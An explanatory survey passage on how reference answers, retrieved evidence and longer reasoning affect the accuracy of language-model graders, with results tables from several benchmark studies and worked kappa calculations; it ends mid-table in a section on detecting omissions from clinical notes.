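# Reference answers and retrieved evidence as remedies for knowledge gaps in AI graders

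## What a grader must know, and the ways to tell it

Language models now grade much of what other language models write. Developers who want to compare two chatbots, filter training data or reward good answers during training rarely have enough people to read every output, so they use a second model to grade the outputs. The literature calls this second model a large language model (LLM) judge or a grader, and the text it grades is the candidate answer.

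*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) separates judgment bias, where features irrelevant to the task sway a grader's verdict, from judgment error, where the grader misjudges an answer because its knowledge or reasoning falls short. One cause of judgment error is a knowledge gap, which means that the verdict depends on a fact the grader does not know. The obvious remedy is to supply the fact, and there are several ways to do so.

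*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 short factual questions, asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Suppose a model replies with a well-formed sentence that gives June 14, 1896. The correct date is June 24, so the sentence differs from a correct answer by one digit and has the same tone, grammar and apparent confidence. A grader that looks for vagueness or self-contradiction will find neither, and it can catch the error only if it gets the correct date from some source.

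A grader without help must work out the correct answer and then compare the candidate answer with it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) explain in *No Free Labels* that putting a reference answer (also called an answer key) in the prompt leaves only the comparison. They liken the unaided grader to a student who could not answer an exam question and now has to mark it without the answer sheet.

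Comparing a short answer with a reference answer is close to trivial. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, used GPT-5 as a grader with the correct answer in the prompt and checked it against exact-matching rules on 70,431 runs. The two agreed on 99.31% of them. GPT-5 was more lenient in 351 of the 483 disagreements. The paper describes this as no systematic tendency; the disagreements do lean toward leniency, but there are too few for it to matter much. Comparison is harder when a right answer can take different forms. Haas and colleagues describe a question about how fast the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon classified stars. The answer in the key was 200 per hour, and a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. Repeated runs of the older grading prompt disagreed about such cases. Haas and colleagues therefore added acceptable ranges to their numeric keys, so a key partly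 reflects someone's decision about how much error to accept.

Working out the truth is a bit easier than it sounds, because the grader sees a proposed answer and may recognise it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 showed the same gap on basketball scores from around 2013. It produced the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. With too little training data, models can neither confirm nor produce a fact, and they never became reliable at both for winning lottery numbers, which few pages repeat. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on an updated fact, the models still confirmed the old answer as well as the new one. A grader that relies on its parametric knowledge (what it learned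 in training, without being shown anything) may therefore pass an answer that used to be true.

### Four kinds of supplied knowledge

A reference answer is a standard of correctness prepared before grading starts, and grading with one in the prompt is called reference-guided grading. The reference answer may be a single date for a factual question, but it usually contains more for a calculation. Krumdick and colleagues had experts write 160 business and finance questions, each with a reference answer that gives the full chain of reasoning as well as the result, and had every reference answer verified at least twice. The grading prompt in *StudyBench* (2026), for physics and astronomy problems, lists the official step-by-step solution and the final answer separately and instructs the grader to judge only the final answer.

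Human experts write some answer keys, but GPT-4 wrote the ones supplied with the benchmark MT-Bench. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 of these and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 because of a sign error; the correct area is 3. Such errors matter because, according to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), a grader should assess the answer against the reference even if the grader's own answer would differ.

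A source document is the text that the candidate answer should be based on, such as the article behind a summary or the passages a system retrieved before replying. Nobody has to verify that the document is true, because the grader judges whether the answer agrees with it, even if the document is mistaken. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) call a grader "informed" when it sees this material and "blind" when it does not. Their blind grader approved a reply claiming that the passages gave no cost for a house extension, when they did give one.

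Retrieved evidence consists of passages that a search returns for use in grading. In search-augmented verification, for instance, a system checks each claim in a long answer against search results. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug dosage that has to match current prescribing information, which may be in neither the prompt nor the grader's memory. Retrieved evidence has weaker backing than a reference answer. A publisher stands behind each page and a search engine has ranked it, but no one has confirmed that it settles the question.

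Tool output is the result that the grader, or a program attached to it, gets from an action such as running code, reading a file or querying a database. You et al. treat the need for it as separate from missing facts, since an agent's account of its own work can read well and still disagree with the state of the files. It is certain that the program returned the result, but whether it tested the right thing depends on whoever wrote the test, which may be the grader itself.

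You et al. write ordinary grading as ŷ = J(x, C), where the grader J turns the item x and a supplied context C into a verdict ŷ. Answer keys and source documents go into C before the grader starts. A tool-using grader repeatedly takes an action, receives an observation, and updates its working state until it gives its verdict. Search results can be part of C if someone else runs the search beforehand, or observations if the grader runs it.

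### What more reasoning can add

The alternative is to give the grader more computation but no new facts. Step-by-step prompting asks it to write out its reasoning before the verdict. Voting runs the same grader several times and takes the majority verdict; Krumdick and colleagues used five runs. Other models have a trained "thinking" mode, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes as an outgrowth of step-by-step prompting that replaces a single pass with more deliberate computation.

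Information theory makes the limit precise. Let T be the correct answer, S everything the grader has to work from (the prompt and its trained weights), and R the reasoning it produces. R can depend on T only through S, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality. Kumar and colleagues invoke it for the input alone and count the grader's world knowledge as a second, unreliable channel; putting the weights into S covers both. If nothing in the prompt or the weights favours June 24 over June 14, a page of deliberation ends in a guess, and five votes are five guesses.

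But the inequality only sets an upper limit on what the grader can extract from S, and a quick pass may extract much less. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it after reading the text that originally led up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with 5% to 15 or 20% of the facts that were not stored (the paper gives both upper ends). Wikipedia is a favourable case, and models have presumably stored far fewer of the facts in a company's internal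 documents or last week's news.

Reasoning can help a model recall facts, and Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) offer two mechanisms for this in *Thinking to Recall*. The first is the extra computation itself. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated over and over, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. The second is priming, in which the model writes down related facts that lead it to the answer. Priming carries a risk, since reasoning traces that contain invented facts end in wrong answers more often. The gains from reasoning can also be small; *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that a cue to reason added 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia and search questions for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that already reasons by default.

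In these experiments, models answered questions. A model checking someone else's answer may have less knowledge left to recover, because seeing the answer has already helped it remember. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort barely changed overall verification accuracy, but made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

Reasoning is more clearly useful when the grader can derive the answer, as with the area of the triangle, where the question contains everything needed. A case analysis in *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds that reasoning helps graders in mathematics and coding, where they have steps to check. On factual recall, graders with and without reasoning mostly agree, and the extra reasoning sometimes brings in irrelevant considerations that lead to a wrong verdict.

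### Verdicts and how to score them

In single grading, the grader marks one candidate answer correct or incorrect, or gives it a score. In pairwise grading, it compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists reference-guided grading as a third format, but a reference answer can be used in either of the other two. Because graders tend to favour an answer based on its position, Krumdick and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted the pair as a tie if the verdict changed.

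Pairwise grading often requires less knowledge than grading answers one at a time. A grader can pick the right answer without knowing the truth if the other answer is absurd. Grading the two answers separately may also fail to show which is right. From the basketball figures above, Davidson and colleagues calculate that if one person proposes the right score and another a wrong one, GPT 5.4 confirms only the right one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, both 10% of the time and neither 17.6% of the time. Krumdick and colleagues found higher agreement with humans in the pairwise format, which they attribute to many of their pairs being easy. Scores from the two formats should not be combined in one ranking.

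To score a grader, researchers compare its verdicts with human ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, did this for GPT-4o's answers. Rounded to 100 verdicts, the result looks like this:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61 | 1 | 62 |
| Grader: incorrect | 11 | 27 | 38 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The one case at the top right is a wrong acceptance, a faulty answer that the grader passed. The 11 cases below are wrong rejections. These terms are less ambiguous than "false positive", which Krumdick and colleagues use for a wrong acceptance and Kumar and colleagues use for a complaint about sound text.

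Raw agreement is (61 + 27)/100, or 88%. That sounds good until one notices that a grader that passed everything would reach 72%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the grader and the humans gave their verdicts independently but kept their own totals. In the table, pₑ = 0.62 × 0.72 + 0.38 × 0.28 ≈ 0.553, so κ = (0.88 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.73. A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means full agreement. The grader that passes everything gets 0.

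Balanced accuracy takes the two kinds of answer separately and averages:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (faulty answers caught / all faulty answers + sound answers passed / all sound answers)

That gives a balanced accuracy of ½ × (27/28 + 61/72) ≈ 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. If the grader's catch rate and pass rate stayed the same but 95 of 100 answers were sound, balanced accuracy would still be 0.91, while kappa would drop to about 0.34. A difference in kappa between two datasets may therefore reflect the mix of answers as much as the grader.

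### What a gain from a key proves

The difference between a grader's results with and without a key should not be read as the effect of missing knowledge, as an early experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows. They had GPT-4 grade two weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, for 20 verdicts. With the default prompt, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of them. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, and to 3 when it was given a key. GPT-4 had written the key itself, in a separate call that didn't show it the candidate answers, so the key added no outside knowledge. Zheng and colleagues observed that GPT-4 could solve a problem on its own and still misgrade it, and that even its step-by-step solutions often repeated the candidate's mistake. The key provided a solution worked out without the misleading answer in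 view. Twenty verdicts from a 2023 model are weak evidence for the size of the effect, but they are enough to show that a key can improve grading without filling a gap in the grader's knowledge.

The finance questions of Krumdick and colleagues show how a reference answer can supply both facts and working. One asks how IFRS 16, an international accounting standard, treats short-term and low-value leases, and the key states the rule. The follow-up applies it to a two-year lease of telephones that starts on April 1 and costs $21,000 in all. Nine of the 24 months fall in the first year, so the expense is $7,875; the company has paid $3,000, and $4,875 remains to accrue. The key to this question gives the grader the choice of treatment, the month count and the arithmetic together. If the grader's verdicts improve with the key, it may have lacked the rule before, or it may have miscounted the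 months. Krumdick and colleagues also sort questions by whether the grader could answer them alone, which helps, but either cause can also produce a wrong answer there. Separating the two would require comparing a grader whose key states the rule but omits the working with a grader that has no key but more room to reason. A question about a single fact, such as Racim's birth date, involves no working, so an improvement there is easier to interpret, although the date might already have been in the model.

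## Giving the grader a human-written answer key

The early reputation of model graders came from a test of whether they preferred the same answers as people. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench from 58 people, most of them graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. But people can prefer a wrong answer, and the paper examined correctness only in the small test on ten maths questions described above. That test counted only wrong answers that the grader accepted, so a grader that marked every answer wrong would have had a perfect score. Twenty verdicts are also too few to show that grading with a key, which led to three failures, is more reliable than step-by-step solving, which led to six.

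MT-Bench's standard pipeline grades maths and reasoning answers against keys written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues found faults in 15 of 40 of these keys, either in the final answer or only in the reasoning. A model could therefore lose points in these two categories for disagreeing with GPT-4's mistakes.

*LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark of regularly renewed questions, avoided model graders because of the same weakness. It tested a grading prompt based on MT-Bench's on competition mathematics and logic puzzles and found the error rates too high, though it noted that a more detailed prompt might do better. It made an exception for graders with access to the true answer, which it said would "of course" be able to judge. That is nearly true for a short answer, but it needs testing for a page of financial reasoning, and Krumdick and colleagues tested it.

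### How much an expert's key restores

Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, produced 1,200 answers to the 160 finance questions (a set called BFF-Bench) and the 40 MT-Bench questions whose answer keys had been corrected. Nine salaried analysts at a financial services company wrote and checked the finance material and graded answers. They could look things up but could not consult a chatbot, and they failed any answer with a wrong part. Each answer got three human verdicts, and all three agreed on 54% of the answers. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% on which the annotators reached no consensus or settled on "not sure". That left 1,036 answers to grade individually and 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

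Five of the six models then served as graders. The sixth, Gemma, could not keep to the verdict format. The graders worked with no key, with their own answer to the question as the key, or with the human key. The prompt used the same wording for both kinds of key and included the statement that "the reference answer is always correct". In all three conditions, graders could reason step by step before their verdict, and the final verdict was the majority of five runs, so any benefit from a key was in addition to that of step-by-step reasoning and voting. None of the five has the trained thinking mode of later models.

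The paper's April 2026 revision gives these kappas for pairwise grading. "Solved" means human annotators had marked the grader's own answer to the question correct, and "missed" means they had marked it incorrect.

| Grader | Solved: no key | Solved: own key | Solved: human key | Missed: no key | Missed: own key | Missed: human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
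| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On questions GPT-4o had gotten wrong, its agreement with the experts was only slightly better than chance without a key and rose to 0.83 with the human-written key. Phi-4's agreement rose from slightly worse than chance to 0.75. The human key also raised agreement by 0.13 to 0.46 on questions the graders had answered correctly. Those gains cannot come from supplying a missing answer, since the grader had already produced a correct one. They fit the earlier finding that a model can solve a problem and still misgrade it.

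The human key also helped in single grading, though the numbers were lower. Over all questions, GPT-4o rose from 0.47 without a key to 0.68 with the human key, and Phi-4 rose from 0.27 to 0.72. A second set of prompts, which Krumdick and colleagues wrote from scratch, gave similar results.

In the single-grading results with the human key, GPT-4o's F1 score is practically the same on questions it had solved (0.86) and those it had missed (0.84). F1 combines the share of passed answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the grader passes. Krumdick and colleagues also report kappa, which is lower on the solved questions (0.59) than on the missed ones (0.81). The likely reason is the mix of answers. If GPT-4o solved a question, other models probably did too, and kappa falls when nearly all answers belong to one class.

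A more serious reservation about these kappas is that the human annotators also had the key, and their guidelines told them to grade as if it were right even when they spotted an error in it. A grader with the human key therefore applies the same standard as the people it is scored against, and that alone produces some of the agreement. This matters little if the keys are right, and these had gone through repeated checks. Even so, one divides $183,160,000 by $550,750,000 and gives 33.24%, when the quotient is 33.26%. The error disappears in the rounded 33% that the key also gives, and the guidelines allow rounding differences. The shared standard would be a larger problem in a field where experts dispute the answers.

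### Why a grader's own solution can make things worse

In the table, having the grader solve the question first raises agreement on every row of solved questions. On missed questions, it lowers agreement for four of the five graders and raises it for none.

The lease question from BFF-Bench shows how this can happen. Suppose the grader misses that the lease began in April and calculates a full year's rent, $10,500. It must then choose between a candidate answer with the correct $7,875 and another with $10,500. With no key, it reads both, and may notice the April start because the first answer says that only nine months fall in the year. If the prompt includes the grader's own solution as a reference that is "always correct", only the wrong candidate matches it.

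A model can often recognise a fact that it cannot produce, as Davidson and colleagues found with basketball scores. A grader that relies on its own answer key loses this advantage, because its grading then depends on whether it can answer the question itself. The gap in GPT-4o's kappa between questions it solved and questions it missed grows from 0.48 without a key to 0.70 with its own key.

The size of the harm is uncertain. GPT-4o dropped from 0.30 to 0.16, but the margins of error are 0.09 and 0.08, so the intervals overlap. In single grading, the results are mixed. On questions the models had missed, using their own keys slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Yi but raised Llama's from 0.13 to 0.23 and Qwen's from 0.08 to 0.21. A plausible explanation is that a wrong key still leads to the right verdict on most wrong answers. If the key wrongly gives $10,500 and the candidate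 answers $9,000, which is also wrong, the grader correctly fails the candidate, though for a bad reason. In pairwise grading, one of the two answers is always right by design, and a wrong key gives the grader no way to identify it.

Graders also passed wrong answers more often when the answers were their own than when they were someone else's. This happened with every kind of key, but the gap was particularly large when graders used their own key or none. The human-written key narrowed the gap and reduced both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

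Whether a grader should write its own answer key depends on how often it answers the questions correctly. This rate is easy to estimate for school arithmetic. Estimating it for a hard new benchmark requires correct answers, and anyone who has those can put them in the prompt instead of having the grader write a key.

### Wrong, irrelevant and verified keys

To find out which property of a human key helps graders, Krumdick and colleagues replaced it with three other kinds of key. Wrong keys were human keys that people had edited, keeping the style but changing a fact or a step to make the final answer false. Random keys came from other questions. Verified keys were GPT-4o's own answers that humans had marked correct. The comparison pools all five graders and covers only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, since the others have no verified key.

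| Key in the prompt | All | Questions the grader had solved | Questions the grader had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Verified GPT-4o answer | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A wrong key was worse than no key, lowering overall kappa from 0.46 to 0.21. All of the harm was on questions the grader could have answered, where kappa fell from 0.56 to 0.22. On questions the grader missed, kappa was about the same with a wrong key (0.24) as with none (0.22), because the grader had little knowledge for the key to override. A wrong key therefore does the most harm to the strongest graders, which solve the most questions.

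The random keys did less damage overall than the edited ones. A passage about annuities is plainly irrelevant to a question about leases, and a grader can ignore it. An edited key reads like a correct one, and graders followed it, passing few wrong answers but failing many right ones. They still passed some right answers, mostly because they claimed the answer agreed with the key when it didn't, and occasionally because they overruled the key. *Judging Against the Reference* treats overruling the key as a failure in its own right.

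Verified model answers came close to human keys (0.61 ± 0.07 against 0.69 ± 0.06), and the intervals overlap. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that any correct answer will do, whoever wrote it, so checking a model's answers is sufficient. That is the natural reading of the table, but the comparison included only questions GPT-4o had solved, which limits the conclusion.

GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly, about 109 of 160. For the other 51 or so, GPT-4o gave no correct answer that an expert could verify, so an expert has to write one. These are also the questions where GPT-4o most needs a key when it grades.

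### A small grader with a key against a large one without

Krumdick and colleagues conclude from their results that a small model with a human-written key, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, can grade better than a large model without one, such as GPT-4o. Qwen 2.5 7B is an open model that runs on modest hardware.

In single grading the claim holds. Qwen with the human key reached a kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no key and 0.52 when it first solved the question to make its own. The second set of prompts gave Qwen 0.63 again and GPT-4o 0.47 and 0.53. In pairwise grading the advantage nearly disappears. Qwen with the human key had an F1 of 0.85, slightly ahead of GPT-4o with no key (0.82) and about level with GPT-4o using its own key (0.86).

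The format probably explains the difference. Many of the pairs are easy, so GPT-4o loses less by having no key. Pairwise grading also disadvantages a weak grader, because a verdict that changes with the order of the answers counts as a tie, and a tie is always marked wrong here.

Graders given a human-written key still differ in performance. With the human key, GPT-4o's pairwise F1 was 0.95, ten points above Qwen's. In single grading, Llama 3.3 70B was the best of the five with a kappa of 0.78, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.68, although GPT-4o had solved far more of the finance questions (68.1% against 46.3%). Comparing a long answer with a long key is a different skill from solving the question, and the best solver may not be the best at it.

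Simpler programs almost entirely lack that skill. Krumdick and colleagues also tested methods that picked the answer in each pair whose text was closer to the human key. Three measures of word overlap gave kappas between 0.15 and 0.28, and the best of five embedding models, which compare texts by approximate meaning, gave 0.35. All five language models did better when grading with the same key.

### Other languages and open-ended instructions

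The graders in these experiments date from 2024 and worked in English. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, report a similar weakness in three languages. They first tested each grader's knowledge of the task, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference answer. Without a reference answer, the graders tended to credit incorrect answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the correct/incorrect verdicts in some settings. A reversed verdict is not necessarily a better one, but on a subset with human annotations, the changes generally agreed with the humans.

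Everything above concerns questions with a right answer. A request for a summary or advice has many good answers, so a reference can only be an example of one. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether such an example still helps. Eleven open models judged pairs of answers from five datasets that include human verdicts, seeing each pair in both orders. Most of the datasets have no human-written references, so GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the graders, wrote the references.

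Adding a reference alone did little. With a standard prompt from earlier work, accuracy was 72.3% without a reference, 73.3% with one the grader wrote itself and 74.0% with one written by GPT-4o. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 71.2%. Shi and colleagues then wrote a prompt that explained the purpose of the reference. They told the grader to check facts, especially numbers, against the reference, to consider why the reference succeeds, and to mark down material that goes beyond it. Accuracy rose to 79.1%. With a simpler prompt, in which the grader only had to choose the answer that more closely resembled the reference, accuracy was 77.7%.

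Shi and colleagues report a gain of 6.8 points over the 72.3% baseline. Some of that comes from better instructions, since their own prompt scored 73.7% without a reference. The remaining 5.4 points are a fairer estimate of what the reference adds when the prompt explains how to use it. The gain also varies by test set. On the MT-Bench pairs, the new prompt scored 76.7%, and an older prompt with no reference scored 76.5%. On an adversarial set, the new prompt scored 74.9%, while the reference-free prompts ranged from 54.0% to 71.5%.

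This finding is in tension with that of Kumar and colleagues, who found that a reference harms grading when it is one of many acceptable outputs. But the tasks differ. A grader comparing two answers only has to tell which is better, while one looking for errors in a single text may treat every departure from the reference as a fault. The size of the benefit also depends on how much more capable the reference's author is than the grader. GPT-4o's references helped weaker models, and Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o itself improved with high-quality human references.

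They also used the method in training. Two small models learned from a stronger model's answers and then graded pairs of their own outputs to produce further training data. Grading with references rather than without them raised the models' scores by 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard, two chatbot benchmarks. Language models grade both benchmarks, so these results don't show whether people would also see an improvement.

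### From generous errors to strict ones

A key changes the kind of mistake a grader makes as well as the number. Graders without a key mostly err by accepting wrong answers, as GPT-4 did on the maths questions and Kranti and Vajjala's graders did in three languages. With a key, most of the remaining errors are rejections of correct answers. On the legal questions of *Beyond Case Law*, the grader wrongly rejected 12 answers for every one it wrongly accepted. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which tests whether a hint at the start of an answer helps models recall facts, checked its grader on questions in several languages. Of the grader's 14 disagreements with the human labels, 13 were rejections of correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) counted 5 wrong acceptances and 66 wrong rejections in 624 answers, mostly where the references were incomplete.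 GPT-5 was an exception because it was slightly lenient on the exam questions of *KCSAT-ML*, though those answers could be matched exactly.

For many purposes, wrongly rejecting correct answers is better than wrongly accepting incorrect ones. A developer who filters training data with a grader that has an answer key loses some good examples but lets in few bad ones. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, 99% of the accepted answers were correct. Strictness can still distort a comparison if it affects one condition more than the other. The same grader understated accuracy by 6.3 points without the hint and by 9.3 points with it, so it measured the hint's benefit as 20.1 points, compared with 23.1 based on human labels. The interval around the 23.1 figure runs from 11.8 to 29.9, so the exact size of the distortion is uncertain.

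### What a key costs

Answer keys have to be written by experts, and developers use model graders because experts are expensive. The finance benchmark is only moderate in size, but its questions took roughly an hour each to write, clean and verify. The total was about 160 hours, or four weeks of one analyst's time.

Answer keys save more expert time as more models take the test. Human grading of six models' answers to the finance questions required 2,880 verdicts, at three per answer, and a seventh model would require another 480. Once the keys are written, grading another model, a new version or a training run takes no further expert time.

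Often somebody has already written the answer key. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives each of three open graders the case, its reference solution and the essay, and takes the median of their scores. It also has them grade the reference solution, the solution to a different case and an essay that merely repeats the facts. A grader that doesn't score the first high and the other two low isn't using the key properly, and this check doesn't require a lawyer. Official answers can also make up for missing expertise in human graders. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the paper's authors, who had no specialised legal training, rated the model's answers using the official answer and the relevant documents, and their ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.88.

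Where no answer keys exist, developers can reduce the work of writing them by having a strong model draft the keys and experts check them. The experts must still write the keys the model gets wrong, and a fluent wrong solution can fool a hurried reviewer just as it can fool a grader. Kranti and Vajjala suggest writing keys for only a sample, comparing the grader's verdicts with and without them, and using the grader without keys only if the verdicts mostly agree.

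None of this helps with questions that are asked only once, so the objection still applies to them in full. A company that wants to grade its chatbot's replies to customers cannot have an analyst spend an hour writing an answer key for each one, since each key would be used only once.

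## Letting the grader think longer with the same information

A company that cannot pay an expert to write an answer key for every customer question can still pay for the grader to reason longer. Most current models have a setting that controls this. Given the same prompt, the same grader can give its verdict immediately or first write ten thousand tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Whether the extra reasoning helps depends heavily on what else the prompt contains.

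### Two answers and no key

*Reasoning Is Not Free* tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as graders. Each grader saw a question and two candidate answers and had to pick the better one. These models can run with thinking on or off, so the same model could be compared in both conditions. Across three collections of answer pairs, thinking helped most in mathematics and coding, where the gains also required the fewest extra tokens. On knowledge questions and safety, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Larger models also had less to gain from thinking because they graded better without it.

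Thinking longer can lead a grader to pick the wrong answer. Suppose one answer gives the capital of Australia as Canberra, and the other gives Sydney and adds two informative paragraphs about the city. A grader that knows the capital picks Canberra if it judges quickly, but if it deliberates, it may start to weigh completeness and helpfulness, which favour the Sydney answer.

Because thinking can waste money or do harm, the paper also introduces a router, a small program that turns thinking on or off for each pair within a fixed budget. Somebody still has to supply the correct verdicts for the pairs the router learns from.

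*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* gives exact figures for the same model family on RewardBench, one of the three collections. In the Reasoning category, the 4-billion-parameter model picked the better answer 77.1% of the time without thinking and 96.1% with it, using 2.45 times the computation. Combining three runs without thinking took three times the computation and raised accuracy only to 77.8%, probably because the runs repeat the same mistakes, while a longer run has room to check the steps. On ordinary chat, where the model was already right 95.1% of the time without thinking, thinking added one percentage point.

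Thinking did not make the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a reliable grader. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 70.3% in the Reasoning category but stayed below chance (50%) on hard chat and safety.

### Short keys and long ones

A grader with a short correct answer in its prompt has little left to work out. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested this on 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Ten reasoning models were given the question, the candidate answer and the verified correct answer. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither the accuracy nor the balance between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Switching models had a far larger effect, moving the share of errors that were wrong acceptances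 by up to 56.1 percentage points.

The 96.5% figure is probably too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ran 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort, and treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the combinations agreed. They settled only the remaining 47 answers by hand, so a mistake shared by nearly all graders would count as a correct verdict. All 60 combinations agreed on 429 answers, which guaranteed every grader a score of at least 71.5%. The study is good evidence that effort rarely changes a verdict when the grader has the answer key, but weaker evidence that the verdicts are right.

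*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with at most 14 billion parameters as graders of answers to mathematics, science and general questions. The graders had up to 8,192 tokens for a reasoned verdict but only 10 for a quick one, which removed the reasoning almost entirely. Thirteen of the models could give both kinds of verdict. Each setting covered 64,824 verdicts, and the prompt always contained the answer key.

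Phi-4, the most accurate grader, scored 89.6% with quick verdicts and 87.2% with reasoned ones. Quick verdicts were better for 8 of the 13 models on mathematics, but reasoned verdicts were better for 8 of the 13 on general questions, sometimes by a wide margin. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B scored 71.4% with quick verdicts and 94.6% with reasoned ones.

Laddha and colleagues attribute the mathematics result to overthinking and suggest that general questions need common-sense inference that does not fit into ten tokens. Both explanations are probably incomplete.

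The quick prompt also included an instruction to look only at the final answer, which is all the scoring program checked. A reasoning grader that failed a solution for a faulty intermediate step would therefore lose a point if the final answer was correct. On WinoGrande, the answer key already gives the pronoun's referent, so the grader doesn't have to infer it. It may have used the extra tokens to work out which option a rambling answer chose.

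A proof is harder to compare with an answer key, because a correct proof may look nothing like the reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave graders an olympiad problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, but not the marking scheme. On 200 proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof and matched the human pass/fail decision 84.0% of the time. At the high setting it used about 10,400 tokens per proof, and the match rate was still 84.0% because the ten verdicts that changed cancelled out.

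GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, behaved differently, with agreement rising from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at the highest. That test used a different set of 200 proofs, which Grayzel had used to choose the graders, so the figures are not directly comparable with Gemini's. The starting score of 0.72 was also very low, since the pass counts for the rest of the benchmark imply that a grader that marked every proof in this sample as failing would have scored about 0.69.

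Grayzel concludes that the value of reasoning effort depends on the model. It may also depend on the starting point, since Gemini's default already included 2,400 tokens of reasoning and GPT-OSS began with very little. Islam and Song (2026) found in *PlaylistEval* that a single model's accuracy rose steeply with more reasoning and then leveled off. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite compared pairs of answers about video collections of roughly 100 hours, using frames and audio that a search had selected. It was right 51.7% of the time with minimal reasoning, which is barely better than guessing, 59.2% with low, 59.5% with medium and 59.7% with high.

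### Finding what a clinical note leaves out

Some hospitals and surgeries use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether a grader notices when such a note omits something, such as the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. The grader always had the full transcript, which contained all the information it needed.

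Fox and colleagues paired each complete note with a copy from which they had removed one fact. They then counted how often the grader scored the incomplete copy lower, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance level. With high reasoning, they also raised the limit on the grader's output from 1,024 to 12,000 tokens. These are the results for 131 omissions:

| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning | Change (95% interval) |
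|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to score accuracy and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 | +0.101 (0.048 to 0.153) |
| Plain request plus a list of the transcript's facts | 0.634 | 0.699 | +0.065 (−0.016 to 0.145) |
| Hand-written prompt with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 | +0.013 (−0.047 to 0.071) |
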